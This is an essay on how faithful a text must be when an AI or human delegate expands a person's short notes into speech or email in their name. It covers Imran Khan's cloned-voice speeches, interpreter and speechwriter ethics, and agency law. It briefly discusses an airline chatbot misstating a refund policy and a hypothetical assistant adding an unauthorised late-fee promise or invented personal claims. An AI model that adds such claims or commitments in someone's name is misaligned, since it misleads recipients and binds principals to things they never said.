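# Faithfulness when AI turns a person's brief notes into full speech in their name

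## Speaking for someone from a few notes

People who cannot or would rather not write out a full message sometimes leave a few words and let someone else write or speak the rest in their name. Secretaries, speechwriters and lawyers have long done this, and language models now do it too. The principal is the person in whose name the message is given, and the delegate is the person or machine that speaks for them. Expansion is turning the principal's notes into a longer text presented as the principal's own. The addressee receives this text and may rely on it, but usually cannot tell which parts the principal supplied. When the principal cannot check the text, the delegate alone decides what the principal appears to have said.

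An early and very public case comes from Pakistan. In December 2023, former prime minister Imran Khan had been in jail since August, and his party, Pakistan Tehreek-e-Insaf (PTI), could not hold public rallies, so it held one online. At the end of the five-hour live stream, a voice resembling Khan's spoke for four minutes over archive footage. According to the AFP account in Dawn's *Ex-PM Imran uses AI voice clone to campaign from jail* (2023), Khan sent a shorthand script through his lawyers, somebody "fleshed out" the script into his "rhetorical lingo", and the party turned the text into audio with a voice-cloning tool from ElevenLabs. A caption reading "AI voice of Imran Khan based on his notes" appeared at intervals. More than 4.5 million people viewed the rally.

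It is unclear who expanded Khan's notes into a full speech. DW's *Pakistani ex-PM Imran Khan uses AI 'voice clone' from jail* (2023) attributes this to the lawyers. Deccan Herald's *Jailed Pak ex-PM Imran Khan uses AI-crafted speech to call for votes* includes a post on X that thanked one person for getting the notes, another for translations and a third for staying up 36 hours to finish in time. The same article carries a different account from Reuters, in which party officials said the speech came from a written version Khan had approved from prison. In Dawn's *PTI blazes a trail with novel use of artificial intelligence* (2023), party aide Azhar Mashwani said Khan had supplied a written message and the software had only put it into his voice.

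These accounts may conflict, or they may describe stages of one process in which notes left the prison, a full text came back and Khan approved it. The phrase "a written version he had approved" could mean the finished speech or only the script that others then expanded.

How much of the speech was Khan's depends on the answer. It opened by praising "the social media team for this historic attempt". If Khan read that line and let it stand, the compliment is his, even if someone else drafted it. If he sent only shorthand, the team may have written its own praise in his voice. The speech also described his determination that day as "very strong", a claim about his state of mind, and put his party's approval rating at over 75%, a factual claim that a critic could hold against him. If he approved the text, these claims are his too, even if they are false.

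Two months later, after the February 2024 election, a speech in Khan's cloned voice announced a victory "with a two-thirds majority", although his party had won only a plurality, as Sloan reported in *Things are absolutely bonkers in Pakistan right now* (2024). If the figure was in Khan's notes, he has to defend it. If whoever wrote out the notes added it, the speech attributed to him a false or at least disputed claim that he hadn't made.

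### Uttering, composing and standing behind the words

In *Forms of Talk*, the sociologist Goffman (1981) divided the everyday idea of a speaker into three roles. The animator produces the sounds. The author selects the sentiments and the words that express them. The principal is the party whose position the words establish, "someone who is committed to what the words say". In casual conversation one person fills all three roles, so the word "speaker" is enough. It is not precise enough when someone reads a deposition aloud, or when an interpreter translates a speech that the original speaker stands behind but did not write. Clark (1996), in *Using language*, gives an example in which a different person fills each role. A spokeswoman reads out a statement that an aide wrote to express the Secretary of State's position.

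In Khan's speech, then, the ElevenLabs tool was the animator, one or more lawyers or party workers were the authors, and Khan was the principal. As far as the published accounts show, AI supplied only the voice. A language model that expands notes acts as the author, and when it also sends the email or speaks on the telephone, it is the animator as well. The person is still the principal but quite possibly has no other role.

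Human speechwriting also separates the roles, but it has a safeguard: the principal must read the speech aloud. On Clark's account, speechwriters take on the President's part while drafting, and the President then delivers the speech like one written without help. Everyone joins in the pretence that the speechwriters were not involved. Delivering the speech makes the principal see every sentence, with a chance to skip any that are unsuitable. A cloned voice or an automatically sent email removes this safeguard, and the audience can no longer infer from the delivery that the principal has ever seen the text.

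Goffman's author chooses sentiments as well as words. *Determining Accountability in AI-Assisted Scholarship* (O'Driscoll and McGreal, 2026) applies his scheme to academic papers written with generative AI and narrows this role. It renames the author the "designer", who works out how to say what the principal has to say. On this account, the human remains the principal by deciding which generated passages to use, editing them and standing behind the result. This seems right for a scholar reviewing a draft, but it fits a few words of shorthand much less well, because the distinction between what to say and how to say it breaks down. To turn a short script into four minutes of oratory, somebody had to decide how much feeling to show, which grievances to dwell on and perhaps which figures to cite. Those are decisions about content, and a principal who never sees the draft has not made them.

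Nor can the model step into the principal's place. van Woudenberg, Ranalli and Bracker (2024), in *Authorship and ChatGPT*, deny that ChatGPT is an author at all, on the grounds that it cannot promise or assert, lacks beliefs and intentions, and cannot take responsibility for its texts. One may doubt the part about beliefs and still accept the part about responsibility, which is all the present case needs. A promise that a model adds to a letter is either the principal's promise or nobody's, and the addressee, reading it over the principal's name, has no way to know which. (Whether the law would hold the principal to it is a further question, and turns on the delegate's authority.)

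### Why an expansion is harder to check than a summary

Checking a summary's faithfulness and coverage requires only the summary and its source. The source entails every statement in a faithful summary, meaning that if the source is true, the statement must be true too. A checker can therefore look for the passage that supports each line of the summary and strike out any line that has no support. Automatic measures of faithfulness follow roughly this procedure. To measure coverage, the checker counts how many of the source's points appear in the summary.

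Let N be the notes and T the text that the delegate produces from them. A summary passes the line-by-line check when N entails every statement in T. An expansion held to that standard could only repeat the notes, rearrange them and spell out their consequences. To become a letter or a speech, T needs additions, meaning material that N neither states nor entails. The check flags every addition and can't distinguish a polite phrase from an invented promise. Requiring only that T not contradict N is too weak, because a short note contradicts very little and almost any promise, reason or apology would pass. Coverage still works as before, but it measures only whether T includes the principal's points, not what T adds to them.

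Even padding can add invented claims about the speaker. In *Lost in the Request* (2026), a study of how the phrasing of requests affects email agents, the researchers wanted long-winded versions of users' questions, so they told a model to change "ONLY the length and packaging, never the meaning". They forbade it to invent any fact about the email in question and had it ramble about "yourself, your day, your workload" instead. This is harmless for simulated users, but in a message from a real person, each aside would be a first-person claim about that person's life that the model had made up.

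Relaying a person's exact words avoids the difficulty. In November 2026 Daily Pakistan's *In Letter to 3 Chief Justices, Imran Khan seeks Urgent Medical Treatment* (2026) reported that Khan, still in prison, had "penned" a letter to three of the country's top judges. Two days later, in The Express Tribune's *Imran Khan's letter based on his exact words, not my recollection* (2026), his lawyer, Salman Safdar, maintained that the letter was based on Khan's exact words, not the lawyer's recollection, and that a second counsel had been present and had taken notes independently. Comparing the letter with both sets of notes would test this claim. The same test would be much less useful for the 2023 speech, because even if two lawyers had produced identical copies of the shorthand script, the match would add no support for the sentences that somebody wrote around it.

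An AI that speaks for someone from brief notes can reduce guesswork by asking them questions. *StepWrite* (2025), a system for composing text by speech, has a model question the user before another tool writes the final text. Its prompt limits the model to gathering the "absolute minimum set of critical details", and directs it towards the core message and, where money is involved, the costs, rather than greetings and closings. The need for these questions suggests that a short request leaves much unsettled. The prompt also reflects a rough judgement that a machine may fill in courtesies without asking, but not details about money. This method works only if the user is available to answer.

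### Whether the principal sees the words

Usually the principal reviews the text before it goes out, and puts real effort into it. The research for *PersonaMail* (2026), an email-writing system, included a study of people composing emails with three existing AI set-ups. The participants first turned their goals into a prompt, then evaluated and refined an imperfect draft, and later started over for the next similar task. An email took them 8 to 10 minutes on average, depending on the set-up. One participant wanted frustration, sadness and apology in different parts of the message, and went through it to confirm where each was expressed. Someone working like this can remove a bad addition with a little editing before the addressee sees it, provided they notice it.

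Some people can correct words written in their name only after readers have seen them. On 4 January 2024 *The Economist* published a guest essay under Imran Khan's name. Four days later, reporters at a hearing inside the prison asked him about it. Dawn quoted him as replying, "I own the column," and saying he had given verbal guidelines and dictated the piece. Dawn reported the next day that he had also said AI put his dictated points into words. People close to him said instead that visitors had passed on his remarks and that someone at the magazine may have assembled them, while the information minister spoke of a "ghost article". Khan's party then told Dawn and other media that nobody had used AI in any way.

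Khan's answer was an endorsement, which is the principal's judgement, on seeing the words, that they would have said them or are content to have them said. It settled whose position the essay stated but did not clarify who or what composed it. It also came after the magazine's posts about the essay had drawn more than 25 million views. If Khan had objected to a sentence, he would have had to reach all those readers to correct it.

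Usama Khilji, a digital rights expert whom Dawn consulted, thought that how the essay was written mattered less than what it said. That is a fair position for this essay, because observers could compare the text with Khan's long record of public statements, and they found it consistent. Most people have no such record. Even with a very full one, nobody can infer from a person's general outlook which day they plan to pay a bill.

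Some principals may never see the words published in their name. Imran Khan has no internet access in jail, and someone else operates his X account, according to Dawn's *State minister says probe underway into who operates Imran Khan's X account*. The News' *PTI founder declines to name operators of his social media accounts* reports that he told investigators he sends his message on to the social media team when someone is able to visit him. By October 2026 his party was disowning the account in court, according to The Express Tribune's *PTI disowns Imran's X account in IHC* (2026). A principal who does not see the posts never endorses them, so the delegate can only predict that the principal would, and nothing ever shows that prediction to be wrong.

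An addition that is acceptable in one situation may be reckless in another. If the AI includes a guess in a draft, the person it is writing for can check it and strike it out. Once the letter is sent, the recipient takes the guess as fact and may act on it.

### A tenant's note

Political speeches are an unusual use of expansion. The following invented case is closer to the everyday one. A tenant in hospital, who will be out of reach for a week, leaves an AI assistant this note for an email to the landlord:

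> rent late, paying 14th, boiler still out, daughter has key, keep it friendly

The first four items in the note are content for the email, and the last is an instruction about tone. The assistant can also see the hospital stay in the tenant's calendar, though the note doesn't mention it. The email will go out under the tenant's name, and the landlord may have it for days before the tenant can read it.

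## What ghostwriters, speechwriters and interpreters may add

An interpreter given the tenant's note would translate the five phrases into the landlord's language and add nothing. A speechwriter would call the tenant, ask a dozen questions, write something longer and warmer, and send it back for approval. Both could consider their work faithful, because their trades have different rules about what an intermediary may contribute, and those rules differ largely because of who can catch a mistake.

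### Interpreters

Interpreters are allowed to add less than ghostwriters or speechwriters. Under the US National Council on Interpreting in Health Care's *National Standards of Practice for Interpreters in Health Care* (2005), an interpreter renders every message "without adding, omitting, or substituting", even if a remark seems redundant, irrelevant or rude. If a doctor uses a technical term that has an equivalent in the patient's language, the interpreter doesn't replace it with a simpler explanation, but may ask the doctor to rephrase. American courts have similar rules. U.S. Courts' *Standards for Performance and Professional Responsibility for Contract Court Interpreters* also prohibits explaining what someone said, and Florida Courts' *Code of Professional Conduct* (2016) prohibits summarising it.

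The stated purpose of the health care rule is to let the other parties know precisely what each speaker has said. The South Dakota Unified Judicial System focuses on the speaker instead, holding that people who face a language barrier should be in the same position as people who don't. A witness who testifies in English chooses how hedged or rude to be, and an interpreter who tidied up another witness's answers would deny that witness the same choice.

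The rule also makes sense because the patient, though in the room, can't check the interpretation. Someone who could check it would hardly need an interpreter. The tenant has the same problem, but the interpreter has a complete utterance to work from, while the tenant's assistant has only fragments.

A user can permit exceptions to a rule that their words be relayed exactly. On US telephone relay services, operators pass on the words of callers with hearing or speech disabilities. They must relay everything verbatim unless the user specifically asks for a summary.

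NCIHC is revising its code, and its *Introduction to the Revised Code* describes a move from strict rules towards judging which action will have the best outcome in context. The draft still bans additions, even helpful ones. In NCIHC's *Prompts and Examples*, which accompanies the draft, the ban covers "adding, omitting, distorting or substituting ideas". The interpreter conveys pleasantries because they build rapport, and keeps the speaker's level of politeness. When a phrase is unclear, the interpreter asks what it means. In one scenario, a doctor at a family meeting about a dying patient says "comfort measures only". This could mean stopping curative treatment, starting hospice care or concentrating on pain relief, so an interpreter who guessed would be choosing which treatment plan the family hears.

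Interpreters can add their own remarks, but they speak as themselves when they do. Under the 2005 standards, an interpreter who needs an explanation says "I, the interpreter, did not understand", and may speak up if everyone has overlooked a patient's life-threatening allergy. Under the draft, an interpreter may mention a transport programme that could help the patient, but must make clear who is speaking. This gets the information to the people who need it without anyone thinking the patient said it.

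Working interpreters often break the no-adding rule. Researchers analysed recordings of 13 paediatric visits by Spanish-speaking families and found an average of 31 interpreting errors a visit. They judged that 63% of the errors could have affected the child's care. Interpreters left out the dose, frequency and duration of antibiotics. One added that a cream for a facial rash should go on the infant's entire body, and another told a mother to put amoxicillin in her child's ears. Even among errors made by the hospital's own interpreters, half could have affected care.

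A later and larger study covered 57 visits to the two largest paediatric emergency departments in Massachusetts. Professionals interpreted at 20 visits, untrained stand-ins interpreted at 27, and 10 had no interpreter. The researchers counted 1,884 errors, about 33 a visit, and judged 18% of them potentially consequential. That share was significantly lower with professionals. Both studies found roughly 30 errors a visit, but the potentially consequential share was 63% in the earlier study and 18% in this one, which is a reason not to treat either figure as a general rate. Both measured possible rather than actual harm to children.

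The researchers sorted the errors into types, which also serve as a first list of ways to misstate a principal:

| Error | What the interpreter does | In an email from the tenant's note |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Leaves something out | Fails to mention that the daughter has the key |
| Addition | Puts in something the speaker didn't say | Tells the landlord about the hospital stay |
| Substitution | Replaces a word or phrase with a different one | Promises payment on the 15th |
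| Editorialisation | Presents a personal view as the speaker's | Complains that the landlord should have fixed the boiler by now |
| False fluency | Uses a wrong or non-existent word | Says the tenant is "withholding" rent, which suggests a refusal to pay |

About half of the errors in the 13 visits were omissions, and only 8% were additions. Expanding notes will probably produce different proportions, because the notes are short enough to cover in full and most of the text is new. Every example in the table except the omission is an addition in the wider sense that applies to expansions.

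### Speechwriters and the charge of deception

A speechwriter may add arguments, jokes, examples, a closing appeal and nearly anything else that an interpreter may not. The communication scholar Ernest Bormann objected to the whole practice in 1961, calling ghostwriting "unethical and deceitful" and denying that such speeches represent a speaker's "honest, independent ability and achievement" (quoted in Świątczak-Wasilewska, 2024, *The ethics of speechwriting in the contemporary practice of the profession*). The objection rests on the classical idea of ethos, the standing that speakers earn with an audience through how they speak. When listeners hear a well-made argument, they credit the speaker with the ability to make it. If somebody else made it, the speaker is letting them credit the wrong person.

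Defenders of speechwriting rightly reply that listeners know about it. The White House has employed speechwriters since the 1920s, and few people now imagine that a president writes every speech alone. But Tarver, whom Świątczak-Wasilewska also cites, thought that most speeches would lose much of their effect if the speaker ended by thanking the writer. Knowing about speechwriters in general seems different from hearing about the one who wrote the speech that has just moved you.

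Another reply is that the writer is like any other hired specialist. One business speechwriter tells sceptics, "You wouldn't take out your own gall bladder." The comparison is weak because patients don't present the operation as their own work.

The better reply concerns ownership. Świątczak-Wasilewska surveyed 20 speechwriters, most of them working for governments, including the speechwriters of several European prime ministers. Most rejected Bormann's charge, in words such as "ridiculous" and "stupid". This is weak evidence by itself, since they were defending their own trade and she had found them through its conferences, but their reasons are more useful. The Swedish prime minister's speechwriter claimed to know, after "hours and hours of dialogue", what the prime minister wanted to say and how, and expected to hear if a draft got this wrong. The writer who worked for Cambridge University's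 vice-chancellor thought nobody should deliver a speech that they don't entirely endorse. Some respondents saw an ethical problem when writer and speaker barely collaborated, or when the speech came from a lobbyist.

Bormann's worry about ability hardly applies to a tenant's email about rent, because the landlord isn't judging the tenant's prose. But a sentence about the tenant's reasons or plans could mislead the landlord if the tenant never had them in mind. Public awareness of ghostwriting doesn't excuse such a sentence, because people who assume that a prime minister has a speechwriter still assume that the prime minister means the pledges in the speech.

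A writer's skill at imitation can make this problem worse. Speechwriters study a client's earlier speeches, reuse favourite phrases and, as the British prime minister's writer put it, look for "things that only this one speaker could say". The ancient Greeks called this ethopoeia, or character-making. According to Bruss, a scholar of corporate speechwriting on whom Świątczak-Wasilewska draws, its main aim is plausibility, meaning that the words should suit the character. But a sentence can suit someone and still be false. "I've been worrying about this all week" would suit many tenants who are late with the rent, including some who haven't worried about it.

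Speechwriters' written rules address falsehood more directly than client approval. Pro Rhetoric's *The Speechwriter’s Code of Ethics* opens by conceding that the work "is and always will be ethically fraught". It commits writers to confronting clients who ask for deceptive or false material, and to serving listeners as well as the speaker. No clause requires the client to approve the text or supply its ideas. Perhaps such a clause seemed unnecessary because the client has to read the speech aloud.

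Written work lacks this check. Pro Rhetoric's *Is there an ethical distinction between ghostwriting and speechwriting* describes media blogger Dan Kennedy's complaint about newspaper articles that appeared under the names of four Senate candidates. Kennedy accepted speechwriters, but pointed out that a ghostwritten article "might never even be seen by the candidate".

### Whose ideas, and whose approval

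Corporate blogs raise the same difficulty, since a company can publish a post under its chief executive's name without the executive ever opening it. Gallicano, Brett and Hopp (2013), in *Is Ghost Blogging Like Speechwriting*, asked American public relations practitioners about this practice. They emailed a random sample of 3,609 members of the Public Relations Society of America and analysed 291 completed questionnaires, a response rate of 8.1%. Respondents rated the statements in the table on a five-point scale. The first three specified that the executive provided the ideas and approved the message, and the last two left this out.

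| Statement | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else may write posts that list the executive as author | 71.1% | 20.7% |
| Staff may answer readers' comments on the executive's blog, without disclosing it | 56.3% | 35.4% |
| Staff may comment on other people's blogs as the executive, without disclosing it | 42.6% | 44.0% |
| An organisation need not disclose an agency's help with posts in a client's name | 44.7% | 37.8% |
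| Organisations should publicly disclose any ghostwriting of executive blogs | 37.1% | 40.9% |

Comparing the first row with the last two suggests that the conditions matter a lot to practitioners, but it doesn't isolate their effect because the question also changes. The first three rows are easier to compare because the executive's ideas and approval are held constant. Across them, support fell from 71% for posts to 43% for comments on other people's blogs. Gallicano and colleagues suggest that people see replies as part of building a personal relationship and are less likely to expect a ghostwriter there. If so, a delegate who handles someone's whole correspondence needs more justification than one who drafts a single announcement.

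The survey also asked how often the two conditions are met in practice. Among the 65 respondents whose organisations had ghostwritten executive blogs, 84.6% reported that the named author always approved the content. Only 27.7% reported that the ideas always came from that author, and another 61.5% that they sometimes did. Many executives therefore approve posts whose ideas started with somebody else. Gallicano and colleagues urge extreme caution with such a small group, and respondents were describing their own employers. The pattern still makes sense, because an executive who reads a good idea from the press office and adopts it has made it their own, much as Khan did with his *Economist* essay when he told reporters that he owned it, while an executive who supplies the idea but never sees the post has no such control over what else it says.

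None of this shows that readers are content. Practitioners whose organisations used ghost bloggers were more likely to approve of ghost blogging, which may reflect experience or self-justification. Gallicano and colleagues argue that the ethics depend on what readers expect, but their survey didn't ask any readers. They reproduce a disclosure from a critic of the practice, in which the executive admits to not writing the posts but still vouches for them, saying "I do read them and I stand behind them".

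Medical journals require more from the people they name as authors. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose criteria many journals follow, reserves authorship for people who contributed substantially to the research, drafted or critically revised the paper, approved the final version and agreed to answer for it. A professional writer who only prepared the text doesn't qualify as an author, but the paper should acknowledge their help. Good Publication Practice 2022, a guideline for company-sponsored research, also calls for disclosing the writer's help and who paid for it.

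These rules are stricter than a speechwriter's because a medical writer may be working for someone other than the named author. If a drug company pays for an article that carries a professor's name, the writer has a reason to slant the findings, and doctors may prescribe based on them. Tanne (2009) reported on a small survey by an online pharmaceutical marketing journal, in which three quarters of respondents, themselves close to the industry, accepted company-paid writers as long as it was clear who wrote the article and who endorsed it.

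Approval of ghostwritten text can involve little scrutiny. myl (2010), in *Academic ghostwriting*, a post on the blog Language Log, accepts that people who publish ghostwritten work need to take responsibility for it, but adds that they usually have assistants to vet it. Signing a text after skimming it for ten seconds, or having an aide approve it, is much weaker evidence of endorsement than revising it line by line, though someone still had the chance to object.

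### When the principal cannot approve

The trades that let writers add freely therefore rely on much the same conditions. The principal supplies or adopts the ideas, the writer knows the principal well or talks to them at length, and the principal sees the text before it counts as theirs. Approval does the most to justify this freedom. The principal's ideas justify only the sentences that restate them, and knowing the principal well only improves the writer's guesses about the rest. Approval covers every sentence, because the principal can strike out any that the writer guessed badly.

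Gallicano and colleagues considered what to do when an executive is travelling and has no time to approve a post. They don't suggest that the ghostwriter carry on with extra care. Someone can update the blog to explain the delay or, better, a guest can write a post under their own name. The interpreter's standards lead to a similar place from the opposite end of the scale: an interpreter with something to contribute says it as the interpreter. (How an AI should tell the addressee who is speaking is a separate matter.)

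There is nevertheless a serious case for letting a trusted delegate write more freely. A secretary who has handled someone's letters for twenty years knows how the employer greets each correspondent, which subjects are sensitive and when an apology is due. The employer has read thousands of these letters and kept the secretary on, which is a kind of approval of the secretary's judgement. Standing instructions strengthen the case. If the tenant once told an assistant, "Whenever I'm late with money, apologise and say when I'll pay," then an apology to the landlord is an authorised addition, because the tenant approved that kind of sentence in advance.

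Refusing to add anything also has drawbacks. The tenant asked for a friendly email, and a bare list of facts about late rent and a broken boiler may seem hostile. Sending nothing would be worse, since the landlord would learn of the missing rent from a bank statement. The tenant might well prefer an email with one slightly wrong pleasantry to either.

The argument works better for tone than for facts. After twenty years, a secretary can predict that the employer would want to sound apologetic, but not why the rent is late this month or whether the landlord already knows about the hospital. Standing instructions can also go out of date. A tenant who normally apologises for late rent may not want to after weeks without hot water.

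The risk of error also grows with each addition. Suppose each addition a delegate makes has a 95% chance of being right, and a letter contains ten independent additions. The chance that all ten are right is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Without review, about four in ten such letters would contain at least one thing the principal wouldn't have said.

More important, the secretary's knowledge depended on review. The Swedish speechwriter could trust their sense of the prime minister's views partly because the prime minister corrected drafts that got them wrong. If the corrections stop, the writer keeps relying on what they learned before and has no way to notice when it is out of date. Closeness is also less common than the best cases suggest. According to research that Świątczak-Wasilewska cites, White House speechwriters since Lyndon Johnson's time have often had weak links to the president and known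 too little about policy to write about it accurately. Fortune (2023) describes company leaders who treat communication as window-dressing and never give their writers the time or candour they need.

An AI assistant with a five-phrase note and access to a calendar is in an even weaker position. It may have read years of the tenant's emails and be able to reproduce their style closely, but this kind of familiarity only makes the text sound plausible. The landlord then has less reason to question a sentence the assistant invented.

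Without the principal's approval, the delegate may add much less than a speechwriter, though more than an interpreter. It can turn fragments into sentences, put them in a sensible order, and use the tone the principal asked for. It can also add what a clear and current instruction covers. It shouldn't add reasons, feelings, personal facts or promises based on a guess, however well it knows the principal. In the tenant's case, it can add a warm greeting and write a complete sentence about paying on the 14th. It shouldn't add "I'm in hospital", even though that is true, or "this won't happen again", which the tenant may be unable to guarantee and which might bind them, depending on the law of agency.

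## When words bind the person they are spoken for

Suppose the assistant adds the sentence "I will pay the late fee" to the tenant's email, though the note didn't mention a fee. The lease lets the landlord charge one, but the tenant would have disputed it after weeks without a working boiler. Can the landlord hold the tenant to the promise?

If a human secretary had written the email, the answer would come from agency law, the rules on when one person's acts have legal consequences for another. American courts often consult the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a summary of principles drawn largely from past cases. It defines agency as a relationship in which one person (the agent) agrees to act on behalf of another (the principal) and under the principal's control. An agent can bind a principal in several ways, and the result for the promise about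 the fee differs under each.

### A secretary who promises too much

An agent has actual authority when, at the time of acting, they reasonably believe, based on what the principal has communicated to them, that the principal wants them to act that way. The secretary's sincere belief that the tenant would pay isn't enough, because the belief has to rest on the tenant's own words or conduct, and "keep it friendly" only expresses a wish about tone. If the tenant had once said, "Whenever I'm late, just agree to the fee," the secretary would have had actual authority to promise payment.

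Even if no one withdraws this authority, it ends when circumstances change so much that the agent should realise the principal would no longer agree. If the landlord has tripled the fee since the tenant gave that instruction, the secretary can't safely rely on it.

The test also leaves some risk with the principal, because a vague note can authorise something its writer didn't want. If the note had read "rent late, will settle whatever I owe", a secretary could reasonably have taken it to include the fee, even if the tenant was thinking only of the rent.

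No principal spells out every step, and Riedl and Desai point out in *AI Agents and the Law* that both lawyers and computer scientists recognise this problem. The law addresses it through implied authority, which lets an agent do what the instructions imply and whatever is "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them. Open Casebook gives the example of a request to repair some brakes, which lets the agent use a half-inch socket without separate permission but hardly covers opening a laboratory to develop new braking technology.

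The tenant presumably wants to tell the landlord when the rent is coming and to get the boiler fixed. A greeting, or a sentence explaining that "14th" means this month's rent, is incidental to those aims. The promise to pay the fee is not, because the email can achieve both without it. The secretary could also be friendly without spending the tenant's money.

Apparent authority can bind the tenant even when the secretary had no permission at all. It exists when the addressee reasonably believes that the agent has authority, and the belief can be traced to something the principal said or did. As Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) explains, actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes, and apparent authority on what the third party does. If the tenant had told the landlord, "My secretary deals with everything to do with the rent," and the secretary then agreed to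 the fee, the landlord would have good reason to rely on it. The landlord can't see the note. The tenant would owe the money and would have a complaint against the secretary, since agents have a duty to stay within their actual authority. (A benchmark for AI delegates turns duties of this kind into checks.)

The secretary can't create apparent authority alone. The Ninth Circuit's *Apparent Agency*, a model instruction for juries, rules out apparent agency that arises "solely from the acts of the alleged agent", so a letter from the secretary that begins "I speak for the tenant" doesn't establish it. But once the tenant has vouched for the secretary, the apparent authority continues after a dismissal until the landlord has reason to know that the secretary was dismissed.

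A related rule, estoppel, can make the tenant liable without any such statement to the landlord. It applies if the tenant carelessly let the landlord believe the promise was made on the tenant's account, or noticed that belief and took no reasonable steps to correct it. The landlord must also have justifiably relied on the promise and lost something as a result, perhaps by missing a deadline to claim the fee.

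Finally, the tenant can adopt the promise afterwards. If the tenant comes home, reads the email and writes back to confirm the fee, they ratify the promise, and it binds them as though they had authorised it from the start. A tenant who pays the landlord a lump sum without reading the email hasn't clearly ratified anything, because people can't adopt a promise they don't know about. If the principal is out of reach, ratification comes too late to help the addressee decide what to do in the meantime.

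### When the secretary is software

An AI assistant doesn't fit this scheme, because agency is a relationship between two persons. A computer program "cannot be an agent", even when it serves as an intermediary, wrote Kleinberger (2011) in a text on agency law. Deborah DeMott, who was responsible for drafting the Restatement, has reached the same conclusion about AI agents. *A Warning on Agentic AI* (Mik, 2026), a review of DeMott's article, gives reasons including that software cannot consent to a relationship, has no legal capacity and has no assets to pay for its mistakes. DeMott regards it as an instrument that a developer creates and a user deploys.

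This could leave the tenant worse off. With a human secretary, the tenant can at least argue that the secretary had no authority. If the assistant is only a tool, there is no second person to blame, and the promise looks like the tenant's own. *Artificial acceptance*, an analysis by the British law firm Cripps, likewise argues that users are bound by contract terms an AI accepts for them and have to bear the risk of using a tool with some autonomy.

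Other lawyers expect courts to keep asking whether the AI had authority to act for the user. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* suggests looking for express authority in the user's commands, settings and permission toggles, and for implied authority in tasks the user has repeatedly let the AI perform. On this approach, the five-phrase note would be evidence in the tenant's favour. But a tenant who had already let the assistant agree to late fees three times without objecting would be in a weaker position.

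Apparent authority is harder to apply. DeMott thinks it could help to establish liability when someone presents a tool to others as able to deal on their behalf. Mik objects that the doctrine requires the third party to perceive two entities, a principal and an agent, and doubts that a shopper distinguishes Amazon from Amazon's bot. The objection is even stronger for an email sent in the tenant's name, because the landlord believes that the tenant, not an authorised assistant, has agreed to the fee. Contract law generally goes by how a reasonable recipient would understand the words, so the landlord may not need agency law.

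American statutes already allow contracts that no human has read. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act calls software that makes contracts an "electronic agent", although it isn't an agent in the Restatement's sense. Every state except New York has adopted the Act, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under the Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts*, which is that state's version, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. An electronic agent can also form a contract with an individual, such as the landlord. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* infers that AI agents can probably make binding transactions for the people who use them.

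The tenant therefore can't escape the promise merely by showing that no human checked the email. Ordinary contract law still decides whether the email created a contract and whether the tenant agreed to the fee.

The best-known decision on a chatbot's statements, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), concerns a business. It was a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt consulted the airline's chatbot, which replied that customers could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket being issued. Another page of the website ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36, and the airline refused a refund.

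Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and that customers didn't have to check one part of the site against another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

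The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, which is narrower than a rule that people must honour whatever their AI promises. Negligent misrepresentation requires a duty of care, an inaccurate or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance and resulting loss. The duty came from the commercial relationship between an airline and its customer, and Air Canada could have checked its own chatbot. A tenant in hospital may owe a landlord no such duty and can't check anything. The decision also fits a false statement of fact, such as "I transferred the rent yesterday", better than a promise about the future.

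The most prominent American ruling of 2026 on AI agents concerned computer-access laws, so it wasn't about words either. Amazon had sued Perplexity under these laws over an AI agent that shopped on Amazon for Perplexity's users. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted an injunction against Perplexity. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judges held that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. Ballard Spahr (2026) quotes them as calling the agent "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes".

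If courts treated speech the same way, the promise about the fee would be the tenant's. But the JOLT Digest attributes the result partly to how Perplexity's agent ran through the user's device, and Mealey's *9th Circuit Vacates Injunction In Amazon Suit Against Perplexity* (2026) notes that the judges stressed the limits of their holding. Who logged in to a website is also a different question from who agreed to pay. Two months earlier, PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) described liability for harm done by AI agents as "wide open".

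Making AI assistants legal agents would create a further difficulty for people who can't be reached. The law treats principals as knowing what their agents know, when those facts matter to the agents' duties. If the landlord replied to the assistant that the fee would double on the 10th, the tenant might count as knowing this while still in hospital. Mik urges caution about applying this rule to AI assistants, because it was made for knowledge in human brains and it is unclear what software knows.

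### Asserting what the principal never considered

Having to pay the fee would not mean that the tenant has said anything about it. Philosophers have asked when a spokesperson's words count as the principal's, and two of them give different answers when the principal has never thought about the subject.

In *Proxy Assertion*, the philosopher Kirk Ludwig compares a spokesperson to a twenty-dollar bill, which works as money only because people accept it as money. A spokesperson can commit a principal, the person they speak for, only because the people involved accept that role. The principal must have authorised the spokesperson, and the audience must understand who is speaking for whom. The principal needn't be doing anything at the time, and may be asleep, unconscious or dead. A tenant in hospital can therefore still be committed by an email that a spokesperson writes to the landlord. But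 if the landlord believes that the tenant typed it, the audience doesn't understand the arrangement, and Ludwig's account doesn't apply in its basic form.

If the email is open about the assistant's role, Ludwig's distinction between the gist of a message and its details applies. When a spokesperson has some freedom over wording, the principal intends the gist but can't have intended every sentence. The principal may disavow anything that goes beyond the spokesperson's instructions or is more specific than what the principal had in mind. Ludwig's example is Sean Spicer, the White House spokesman. When Spicer claimed in 2017 that Hitler hadn't used chemical weapons, nobody took the Trump administration to be committed to that claim.

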